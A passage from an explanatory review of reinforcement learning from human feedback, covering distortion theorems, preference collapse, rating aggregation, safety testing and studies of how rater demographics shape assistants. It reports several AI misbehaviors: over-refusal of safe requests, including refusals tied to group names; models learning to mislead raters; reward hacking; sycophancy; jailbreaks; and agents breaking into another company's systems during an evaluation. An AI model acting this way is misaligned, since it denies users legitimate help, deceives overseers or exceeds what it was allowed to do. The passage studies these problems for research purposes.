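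A further theorem applies the same reasoning to the assistant, comparing the trained policy with the best policy for one group alone. The shortfall also grows with ε × (1 − η), and its guaranteed minimum is larger when β is smaller. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but the standard is very demanding, since no training method could produce one assistant that is ideal for two groups who want different things. The theorem also doesn't cover a group whose preferences lie between those of two others.

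Their experiment with film reviews is more troubling in one respect. Most of the simulated raters wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, while a minority wanted short text and hardly cared about tone. Short, positive text would have satisfied both groups, but the trained model wrote positive text and ignored length. Since nobody objected to short text, the minority's votes should have had some effect, so the result may depend on how the researchers ran the training.

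Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider the population's average benefit instead of one group's ideal. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means a method can achieve as little as half the best possible average benefit. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. A number c sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At c = 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from the other chooses correctly 99.3% of the time.

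They prove that if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

when there are many possible answers. At c = 5 the limit is about 2.5. The proof constructs a population whose votes contain no useful information. For instance, suppose that one answer is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0.1 to those 80% and nothing to the 20%. The special answer has an average value of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. But the small group votes for the special answer almost every time, and the large group votes against it only 62% of the time. It therefore wins half of its comparisons, as every other answer does, and no analysis of the votes can pick it out.

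Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with no KL constraint, its distortion is at most the square of the limit (about 6.4 at c = 5) and, for large c, at least about c. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote, rather than one that maximizes a single score.

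With a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with c. In the case that proves this, raters mostly compare answers with one that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits the rare comparisons poorly in order to fit these frequent ones, so the two answers the policy must choose between have misleading scores. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting model. The exponential result is therefore more useful as an argument against reusing old comparisons for a new model than as an estimate of RLHF's usual distortion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply titled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

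In October, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended the analysis in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They consider assistants that have some information about each user, such as saved settings, and can use it to give different people different answers. Their method achieves the same limit simultaneously in every group the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. It needs only one comparison per person, but it needs enough people from the smallest group.

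### When the majority takes everything

An assistant can fail to represent its raters even if the reward model represents them perfectly, as Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). If 51% of raters prefer one answer and there is no KL penalty, the policy that maximizes reward gives that answer every time. Nash learning does the same, according to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), so a method with the best possible guarantee for the average can still produce an assistant that never gives the answer the other 49% prefer.

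A KL penalty does not restore the balance, because it pulls the policy towards the starting model, not towards the raters. Xiao and colleagues show that the policy reproduces the raters' split when β is 1 and the starting model gives all the answers equal probability. In the earlier example with β at 1, the starting model gave A three times the probability of B, so B got only 44% although 70% of raters preferred it. If the starting model had made A 99 times as likely as B, B would get only 2%. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise that to 98%. Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a minority's preferences practically disappear.

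In their tests on two language models, the starting model usually gave one of two randomly generated answers nearly all of their combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability shrinks with each added token. But this test compares exact wordings, and users care about the kind of answer. A calmer draft can be worded in thousands of ways, so the imbalance between calm and angry replies may be much smaller.

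Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty to make the policy match the raters' split, and in their experiments it moved the policy closer to that split. Whether that is desirable depends on the request. If someone asks for a drink suggestion, an assistant that sometimes says tea and sometimes coffee seems reasonable. But if 40% of people prefer the angry message, matching the split gives it to a random 40% of users, who are not necessarily the ones who want it. When 60% prefer B, always giving B satisfies 60% of people, while matching the split satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If some raters prefer a dangerous answer, matching the split means giving that answer to a random share of the users who ask.

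### Majority vote, average or every rating

When several people rate the same comparison and, say, three of five prefer A, developers also have to choose what to pass on to the reward model.

| Method | What training receives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A is better | The size of the split and the two opposing votes |
| Average | 60% for A | Who disagreed, and whether five people voted or five hundred |
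| Every rating | Five votes, each with a code for the rater | Nothing yet, but an ordinary reward model ignores the codes |

Majority voting exaggerates a pool's preference before training begins. If 56% of a pool prefers A on each of many similar requests, a majority of five raters chooses A on 61% of them. With 101 raters per request, the figure is about 89%. Paying for more raters per request therefore makes the data more lopsided if the developer keeps only the majority's choice. With five raters and β at 0.1, the assistant gives A 99% of the time, compared with 92% when it is trained on individual ratings.

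Averaging the ratings avoids this exaggeration. If each comparison has the same number of raters, an ordinary reward model learns the same scores from the averages as from the individual ratings. This is because the loss for a 60% label is the average of the losses for three votes for A and two for B.

Majority labels and averages don't show which raters disagreed. Suppose every comparison in two projects splits 60 to 40, but the same 40% of raters lose every time in the first project, while everybody in the second is in the minority on some requests and in the majority on others. The averages are identical. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and have other chances to win, which is true only of the second project. He also suggests that developers who treat ratings as evidence or authority may want to give extra weight to the ratings of a minority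 with very different preferences. Majority labels and averages don't give them enough information to do so.

With a fixed budget, developers must also choose between collecting many ratings of a few comparisons and one rating each of many. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Judging with Confidence* by training language models to predict what share of raters would prefer each answer. Models trained on one rating for each of 50,000 comparisons predicted the shares more accurately than models trained on ten ratings for each of 5,000. But the researchers also used a different training method for each set, and the ratings came from a language model playing invented people. With only one rating per comparison, developers also can't tell which comparisons people disagree on.

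None of these methods recovers how strongly people feel. Developers can ask raters directly, with a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", though raters will differ in how they use it.

### Where raters agree

A defender of the single reward can reply that most of these examples involve close votes, while the harms that matter most are clear-cut. Suppose that 98% of younger people and 94% of older people want the assistant to refuse to help with a poisoning. Support for refusal is then 97.6% in the skewed pool and 96% in the population. With β at 0.1, the assistant refuses practically every time in either case.

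The theory supports this reply. If every rater's favourite answer is B, B also has the highest Borda count, because each rater is at least as likely to choose B over any given alternative as to choose some other answer over that alternative. Brodkey and colleagues prove a related result for methods like theirs, whose policy no fixed mix of answers would beat by much in a vote within the group. If the KL constraint allows the policy to give the group's favourite answer, the distortion for that group approaches 1, meaning no loss, as its members come closer to sharing that favourite.

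However, raters in a skewed pool can agree more than the population does. If younger people prefer an answer 95% of the time and older people 20%, a pool with 90% younger raters shows 87.5% agreement, while a population with equal numbers of each is split 57.5 to 42.5. A developer who uses the pool's agreement to set aside the clear-cut cases will include some that divide the population.

The theorems of Gölz and colleagues and Brodkey and colleagues also assume that every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, so a 3% minority can lower the average by at most 0.03. Without that limit, an answer that makes 97% of people better off by 1 unit each and the other 3% worse off by 100 units each lowers the average by about 2. Broad agreement therefore makes a single reward safe only if the people who disagree don't have far more at stake.

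A single reward can fail even on clear-cut harms if raters answered different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. The model fitted only to harmlessness ratings scored a harmful reply above a safe one for 4% of the prompts. The model fitted to both kinds of rating did so for 25%, because a harmful reply often looks more helpful than a refusal. Even a perfectly representative pool of raters could have produced the same conflict if they had answered the same two questions.

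Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a single model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, instead of fitting separate models and weighing their scores against each other. A wide range suggests that the ratings conflict. When they ranked answers by the low end of the range, the harmful reply ranked higher for 13% of the prompts. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model. They tested only the reward models and did not train an assistant on these scores.

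## Testing whether the trained assistant is safe

A reward model can correctly predict which answers raters preferred and still produce a bad assistant, because reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards answers that no rater compared. Developers therefore also have to test the assistant, by sending it requests and counting harmful answers, false statements and refusals. A useful test includes harmless requests, because an assistant that refused everything would pass a test that counted only harmful answers.

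### Results from 2022

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the model they started from. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

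The results for toxic language depended on the instructions. When the researchers told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much worse than GPT-3's, because training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic of all, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain the reduction. Raters also liked that version least, and the researchers suspect that it wrote very short or broken replies. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of stereotypes.

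Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness training made assistants much harder to provoke into harmful replies than helpfulness training alone did. They also tested their reward models on a few thousand conversations that another team had collected and labelled. The reward models gave significantly lower scores to replies the other team had labelled harmful, which suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of one group of crowdworkers. Reinforcement learning made the assistants' text about every racial and religious group more positive, but differences between groups remained.

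Raters who tried to make DeepMind's Sparrow break one of 18 rules succeeded in 8% of conversations. Presumably, more skilled attackers would succeed more often, and people asking ordinary questions would see fewer violations.

Sparrow broke most rules far less often than a baseline model given only a prompt that demonstrated good behaviour. But Glaese and colleagues found no improvement for stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. They suggest three reasons. Sparrow often found web pages that supported a stereotype or a piece of medical advice. Many of the raters who compared answers had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred answers that broke them. To protect raters' well-being, the researchers had also collected less data on these rules. This may have left users less protected from insults.

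### How much the human ratings contributed

The clearest way to measure the effect of harmlessness ratings is to train two assistants that differ only in whether their training included those ratings. Bai and colleagues' comparison comes close to this. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment, using Anthropic's released preference data to train three small, older language models that had received little or no safety training. The models refused at most 1.4% of unsafe test requests when trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, and between 44% and 63% when the harmlessness comparisons were added.

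The other early results have more than one cause. InstructGPT learned from example answers as well as comparisons. Sparrow generated eight answers to each message, half of them using a web search, and its reward models picked one. The 8% figure therefore reflects this selection as well as the reinforcement learning.

The effect of human ratings is even harder to isolate in current assistants. Developers train them over many rounds, may combine human ratings with AI feedback and rewards based on written rules, and may use separate filters to block some answers. They publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model, but a low rate of harmful answers there reflects all these measures together. To find out what the human ratings contributed, the developer would have to train another copy of the model without them.

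Outside auditors can still test how the finished product treats different people. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, using requests about race, religion, gender and disability. It reports systematic gaps in protection that don't show up in overall toxicity scores. Such an audit can identify which groups a model serves badly, but not which stage of training is responsible.

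### Answers that raters cannot check

If everyone in the target population rated every comparison, the bias from an unrepresentative pool would disappear, but some failures would remain because people can't always tell whether an answer is good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. If most people miss the same error, a larger or more representative group will miss it too.

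If raters reject obvious mistakes but accept subtle ones during training, the assistant learns to avoid only the obvious ones. It can also learn to sound confident or to flatter the user (sycophancy) if raters reward that.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and students with experience of programming had ten minutes to test it. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning:

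| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers that people approved, in percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot-comparison site | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the reading task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people thought to try. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

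These figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They say they don't question the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. One corrected experiment doesn't settle what would happen in the others, but the numbers in the table are not reliable estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The reward in the programming experiment also used no human ratings, although Wen and colleagues found that it matched people's judgements almost as well as those judgements matched each other.

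Giving raters better tools addresses this problem more directly than better sampling does. Raters saw the web passages Sparrow had used, and they judged 78% of its answers with such evidence to be plausible and supported. Glaese and colleagues caution that an answer can pass this test and still be false if its source is wrong.

### Exploiting errors in the reward model

A reward model's scores contain errors even when every rating is accurate. When a policy shifts towards the highest-scoring answers, it produces more good answers but also more that the reward model overrates. Suppose that half of the variation in scores between possible answers reflects real quality and half is error, and that both follow a bell curve. On average, half of the highest-scoring answer's lead over the average answer is then error. Real quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. It can fall if the errors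 are much larger for unusual answers, which strong training leads the policy to produce.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model as a simulated human rater. Its preferences served both as training data for smaller reward models and as the standard for judging answers. As the researchers optimized answers against the smaller models, the answers first improved by the simulated rater's standard and then got worse. This decline is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. It occurred even though the simulated rater was the entire target population and so represented it perfectly.

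Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more ratings can help. In their simplified model, the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of rated answers that are relevant to a given request. K is the KL divergence the developer allows between the policy and its starting point. The part with M comes from the fact that the best of n random draws from a bell curve beats the average by at most about σ√(2 ln n). M comparisons cover no more than 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the developer can't use the ratings to identify anything better than the best of those.

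If p is 1%, the maximum gain is 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so collecting a hundred times as much data raises it by only 37%. With 10,000 comparisons, raising K above 5.3 doesn't increase the maximum gain, but it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with the logarithm of the amount of data. The formula's general shape closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, but the experiments also used a reward model in place of people.

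Bai and colleagues looked for the same problem in real ratings. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The policy's scores from both reward models rose together until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave it higher scores than the other one did. The same pool of crowdworkers supplied both halves, so a difference between raters and the public can't explain the gap. The test may understate the problem, because two reward models fitted to similar data can share errors.

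To fix this, they collected new comparisons of the latest assistant's answers roughly every week and refit the reward model. In a controlled test, crowdworkers clearly preferred an assistant trained on a mixture of old and new comparisons to one trained only on old ones. Both datasets had about 44,000 comparisons, so the improvement came from asking people about different answers.

### Refusing harmless requests

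Over-refusal can be a form of overoptimization, in which training raises harmlessness scores very high but neglects helpfulness. Bai and colleagues examined an early policy that recommended therapy to anyone who sounded displeased. Its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the raters' comparisons, while its helpfulness scores were ordinary.

The comparisons also gave the assistant poor examples to learn from. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful in Anthropic's dataset. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The other 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

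They then tested their small models on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests mixed with safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused fewer than 0.2% of the safe requests, while the three models trained on the full dataset refused 34%, 16% and 26%. For one of the three, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of replies, up from 0.1% with the helpfulness comparisons alone, and many of these replies said that the assistant hadn't understood the question.

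The experiment probably exaggerates the dataset's effect in ordinary RLHF, because the researchers trained their models to imitate the preferred replies, including the failed ones in the harmlessness data, before using direct preference optimization. A reward model trained on the same data learns only that a nonsensical reply is better than an abusive one, which is true, and Bai and colleagues did not have their models imitate these replies. The audit also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it may have counted some confused replies as refusals.

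Even so, the poor quality of the options was a problem, and it had little to do with who was choosing. Most people in any population would pick nonsense over a racist insult.

Refusals also varied with the group a request mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted 50 identity terms into the same questions about discrimination. One model refused 92% of the safe versions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those that mentioned "older" and 30% of those that mentioned "young". In Anthropic's data, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in attempts to provoke harm, and "old" and "young" more often in ordinary requests for help. The models had apparently learned to treat some group names as signs of danger. A Black user with an innocent question about discrimination would then get less help than other users.

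To test this explanation, the researchers removed every conversation whose request contained one of the 50 terms and trained the models again. Refusals of safe requests fell for almost all the terms. On XSTest as a whole, these refusals fell from 34% to 23% for one model and from 26% to 21% for another, but rose by one percentage point for the third. Refusals of unsafe requests also fell for all three models, so part of the change was a weaker overall tendency to refuse.

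Adding ordinary questions about Black people and Muslims to the helpfulness data would be a more direct remedy than recruiting more Black or Muslim raters. Those raters might have noticed the pattern, but if the developer had still asked them to provoke the model in one task and seek help in the other, their hostile test messages would probably have mentioned these groups too.

### Harms missing from the requests

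An assistant can learn only indirectly about a harm that never came up in training. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the crowdworkers' attempts to provoke harm into ten main topics. Nine were racist language, theft, other illegal activities, pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence and drugs. The tenth was harmless questions, such as what the model would write with alphabet soup. Bad medical or legal advice is not among the main topics, though it may occur in individual conversations. The dataset also has no severity labels, so a comparison about a crude joke counts as much as one about a violent crime.

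People seem to think of insults and crimes when asked to look for harm. Sparrow's raters rarely tried to get financial advice when they were looking for any kind of harm, even though their instructions listed it as an example. At least 19 conversations revealed harms outside DeepMind's rules, and all of them involved either false information or information that is dangerous to share.

A wider range of raters would help with testing because they would find a wider range of harms. It would not be enough, because anyone can overlook a harm that isn't obvious, such as a wrong dose in a friendly answer. Assigning raters a specific harm to look for turned up more violations of the rule against it, and this works with any pool of raters.

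Casper and colleagues note that RLHF has not made models robust to people who deliberately try to get around their training. These people can disguise a request in far more ways than raters can cover, whoever the raters are.

### Which problems better RLHF could solve

Casper and colleagues sort the weaknesses of RLHF by a different question. They call a problem tractable if developers could address it by using RLHF better, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Applied to the failures above, with each one placed in their closest category, the two questions give different answers:

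| Failure | Would it remain if everyone had rated? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The raters differ from the target population | No | Tractable |
| Training requests miss some kinds of harm | Mostly | Tractable |
| People deliberately get around the training | Yes | Tractable |
| Raters can't judge hard answers | Yes | Fundamental |
| Wrong answers persuade raters | Yes | Fundamental |
| The policy exploits errors in the reward model | Yes | Fundamental |
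| Refusals depend on surface features | Yes | Fundamental |
| One score stands for people who disagree | Yes | Fundamental |

Casper and colleagues describe their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and it depends on what counts as RLHF. If a language model points out possible errors in an answer before a person rates it, one could call this a better form of RLHF or a different method. A problem can also be fundamental without being severe. Raters can't reliably judge a long proof, but many harms in chat, such as threats, are ones they can judge. Switching methods may not help, since Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many of these problems are not unique to RLHF. They recommend combining several safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

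Their classification may be too optimistic about raters. Drawing a sample that matches a known population is tractable, but whether that population should be users, the public or those at risk depends on whose interests count, which can't be settled by a sampling method. They do recognize part of this difficulty when they classify using one reward for a diverse society as a fundamental problem.

*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects to claims by companies and researchers that crowdworkers' ratings make a model conform to human values, and calls training on human or AI feedback "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, including the company, the users and the setting, so technical training has to be part of a wider effort that draws on ethics and on research into the safety of complex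 systems. Chehbouni and colleagues similarly argue that developers should treat privacy leaks, crime and Islamophobia as separate problems, each with its own experts, instead of combining them in one harmlessness dataset.

One can accept this criticism and still value RLHF. Even if RLHF is insufficient alone, it may prevent a great deal of harm, as the comparisons between assistants with and without harmlessness ratings indicate. An analysis of the wider system can show which behaviour to change, but developers then need a way to change it. Ouyang and colleagues also claimed much less than critics suppose. They wrote that they had aligned a model to a specific group of people for a specific application, and that they were not claiming this group was the right source of preferences. The criticism applies better to anyone who presents the result as alignment with humanity.

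The need for other measures is clearest when an assistant acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a long task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity evaluation. The harm in such a task can come from a long series of commands that each look reasonable. Raters who compare two chat replies judge only a few paragraphs of text, and their ratings were not designed to govern an agent's work. Casper and colleagues point out that developers with limited budgets already have to choose between collecting many ratings and including long conversations. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse.

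## Measuring how the choice of raters changes the assistant

To find out whether different raters would have produced a different assistant, researchers have to train at least two assistants that differ only in who rated their training data. Few have done this. Most studies examine only the ratings, as the work on DICES did, or examine a finished product whose raters nobody outside the company can identify.

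### What a fair test needs

Suppose a developer trains one assistant on women's ratings and another on men's, and the first gives the angry message less often. Gender may not be the reason. The women may have rated different requests, seen worse answers, or given more ratings, and more ratings usually strengthen the effect of training no matter who gives them. A fair test therefore changes only the raters and keeps the requests, answers, instructions, number of ratings and starting model the same.

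Even then, the gap between the two assistants has several sources:

observed gap = group difference + luck in who took part + luck in training + error in the test

The group difference is the average gap the developer would find after repeating the whole exercise with many samples of women and men. The gap from any single sample will differ from that average, because another hundred women would have rated somewhat differently. Training is also partly random, for instance in the order of the comparisons, so two runs on identical ratings produce slightly different assistants. The last term includes any bias in the person or model that judges the finished assistants.

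A placebo comparison shows how much chance contributes. The developer splits the female raters at random into two halves, trains an assistant on each half's ratings, and measures how much the two assistants differ. If they often differ as much as assistants trained on equally large groups of women and men, the experiment gives no evidence of a group difference.

The women in a pool may also be younger or more liberal than the men, so the group difference can't be attributed to gender alone. A developer deciding whom to recruit can mostly ignore this, because hiring more women also brings in any traits that go along with gender in the pool, but it matters more to someone who wants to explain the result.

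### An experiment with 1,095 raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, come close to a fair test. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants. Each person rated five answers, drawn from a pool of 1,761, on five scales: toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity, and emotional awareness (how well the model recognizes and considers the user's emotions). This produced 27,375 ratings, 5,475 on each scale.

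The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train seven open models on one group's ratings at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether the reply showed emotional awareness.

The groups had already differed as raters. Compared with women, men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White ones. To make the odds easier to picture, the second column of this table supposes that 40% of the first group agrees that an answer is toxic or emotionally aware:

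| Raters compared | Share who agree | Model trained on the first group, compared with the second | Effect of training on everyone's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 40% and 35% | Toxicity 0.035 lower | Toxicity 0.242 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | 40% and 46% | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher | Emotional awareness 0.083 higher |
| White and Black participants | 40% and 49% | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher | Emotional awareness 0.083 higher |

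The choice of raters affected toxicity about a seventh as much as whether the model had this training, and affected emotional awareness more than half as much. This comparison is rough because the models in the last column learned from more ratings.

Ali and colleagues found that the choice of rater group had no significant effect on the scale the raters were not rating. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not detectably change emotional awareness. This is a little surprising, because the two qualities otherwise moved together. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on the emotional-awareness ratings. The choice of raters may have had an effect on the other scale that was too small to detect.

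In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Strictness alone can't explain this, because DPO learns from comparisons, and the researchers treated the better-rated of two answers as the preferred one. If every woman had rated every answer one point more toxic than a man would, both groups would still have ranked the answers in the same order, and the two models would have turned out alike. Either the groups ranked some answers differently, or one group's ratings were more consistent. Consistency probably doesn't explain the gender result, since inter-rater agreement on toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.38 among both women and men.

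### How far to trust the result

Each participant rated five answers drawn at random from a shared pool, according to the extended version of the paper. The 138 Black participants therefore supplied at most 690 ratings on each scale. If the researchers used all of these and drew 690 of the White participants' ratings at random, only about three in ten of the answers in one training set would also have appeared in the other. This mismatch does not systematically favour either group, but it adds to the random variation from who happened to take part.

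That luck also weakens the statistical evidence. The reported p-values run from 0.001 to 0.010, and Ali and colleagues stress that the effects held across all seven models. But all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings, so a chance quirk in those ratings would have pushed every model in the same direction. The p-values are therefore good evidence that the gap would appear in another model, but much weaker evidence that it would appear with new raters. The researchers report no placebo comparison, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment.

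The comparison of White and Black raters may also be partly a comparison of countries. Nearly half of the participants lived in Germany and read the answers in German translation, and presumably few of them were Black.

The choice of judge is a bigger problem for anyone interested in representation. GPT-4o-mini gave the models trained on Black participants' ratings lower scores for emotional awareness, but Black readers might have scored them higher. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on 50 replies, which gives some assurance that the scores were sensible by the experts' standards but doesn't show whether they match each group's. Language models do agree with some groups more than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, built profiles of language models' judgements from several datasets and compared them with human annotators. Profiles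 from three of the datasets consistently resembled women aged 30–50 from Oceania most and men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa least. A better test would have both groups of raters judge both assistants.

The experiment also covers a narrow range of situations. All the requests concerned gender, and one uncensored model wrote all the answers, sometimes with instructions such as "answer as someone who believes in patriarchy". The seven trained models were also uncensored, and they were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Two of them did no better than guessing on a standard test of general knowledge. An assistant that has already had safety training produces much less toxic text, so a gap of 0.035 could shrink to almost nothing. The gap might also be larger on a topic that divides people more.

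Raters within each group often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 would be perfect, so a model trained on "conservative" ratings learned an average of conflicting judgments.

Other research on who labels the data has mixed results. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) asked people how a moderation system should treat pairs of sentences to be fair, and found that age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity affected the answers. Models trained on different groups' answers then differed in accuracy on the same test set. These models predict human judgements, as a reward model does, so the study supports the idea that the choice of raters can change the reward model, which is the first step in changing the assistant.

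*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a null result from Orlikowski and colleagues in 2023. They gave a model a separate component for each group of annotators, such as each age bracket, to help it predict the labels those annotators would give. It predicted no better than a model without this information, or than one whose annotators had been shuffled into random groups. The random groups serve as a placebo comparison, which Ali and colleagues lack. The 2026 paper reports that combinations of traits do help substantially. In both studies, as in DICES, a single trait is not much use in predicting a person's labels.

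### What to do with disagreement

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and changed how they combined the ratings. This made a larger difference than replacing women with men. They report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement among raters may be "an essential safety signal".

Majority voting does lose information, but the five training sets in this experiment were not the same size. The researchers do not report the sizes. Their descriptions of the methods imply roughly these:

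| What training received | Approximate number of toxicity labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 260 | 0.039 |

According to the extended version, requiring full consensus "results in fewer examples". Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so the full-consensus set must have been about a twentieth the size of the largest. The experiment can't show whether its poor result came from the lack of data, the loss of disagreement, or both.

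Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because each produces one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did. Like a vote, a rounded average hides disagreement, because ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, just as three ratings of 3 do. But it keeps a compromise between the raters, which a vote discards.

Voting was also at a disadvantage here because each answer had about three raters, who chose among five ratings. Often there was no majority, so the researchers picked one of the tied ratings at random. This would explain why voting did hardly any better than using a single rater. It might have done better with two options and more raters.

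The number of points on the scale had a smaller effect. Reducing the five-point ratings to "agree" or "disagree" lowered the benefit from 0.242 to 0.198, but the researchers dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, so it again had less data.

In a comparison using equal amounts of data, the training algorithm made the largest difference. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO reduced it by 0.020. That difference is four times the gap between women's and men's ratings. A developer with these models and ratings would have gained more from choosing the better algorithm than from choosing between women's and men's ratings, but would still have to decide whose view of toxicity the assistant should follow.

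### PRISM: who chooses, and who is satisfied

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a public dataset that links ratings of answers to details about the raters. It contains 8,011 conversations, collected in late 2023, between 21 language models and 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own requests, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100.

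The researchers recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies and balanced them by gender where they could. All participants used Prolific and spoke English. The full pool is more White, Western and educated than the world's population, and even the census-matched samples were somewhat skewed.

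Participants could also influence a trained assistant through the requests they make, an effect that Ali and colleagues deliberately excluded from their design. In PRISM, women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. The PRISM researchers tested for links between identity and topic, and 11% of those links passed a threshold that about 1% would pass by chance.

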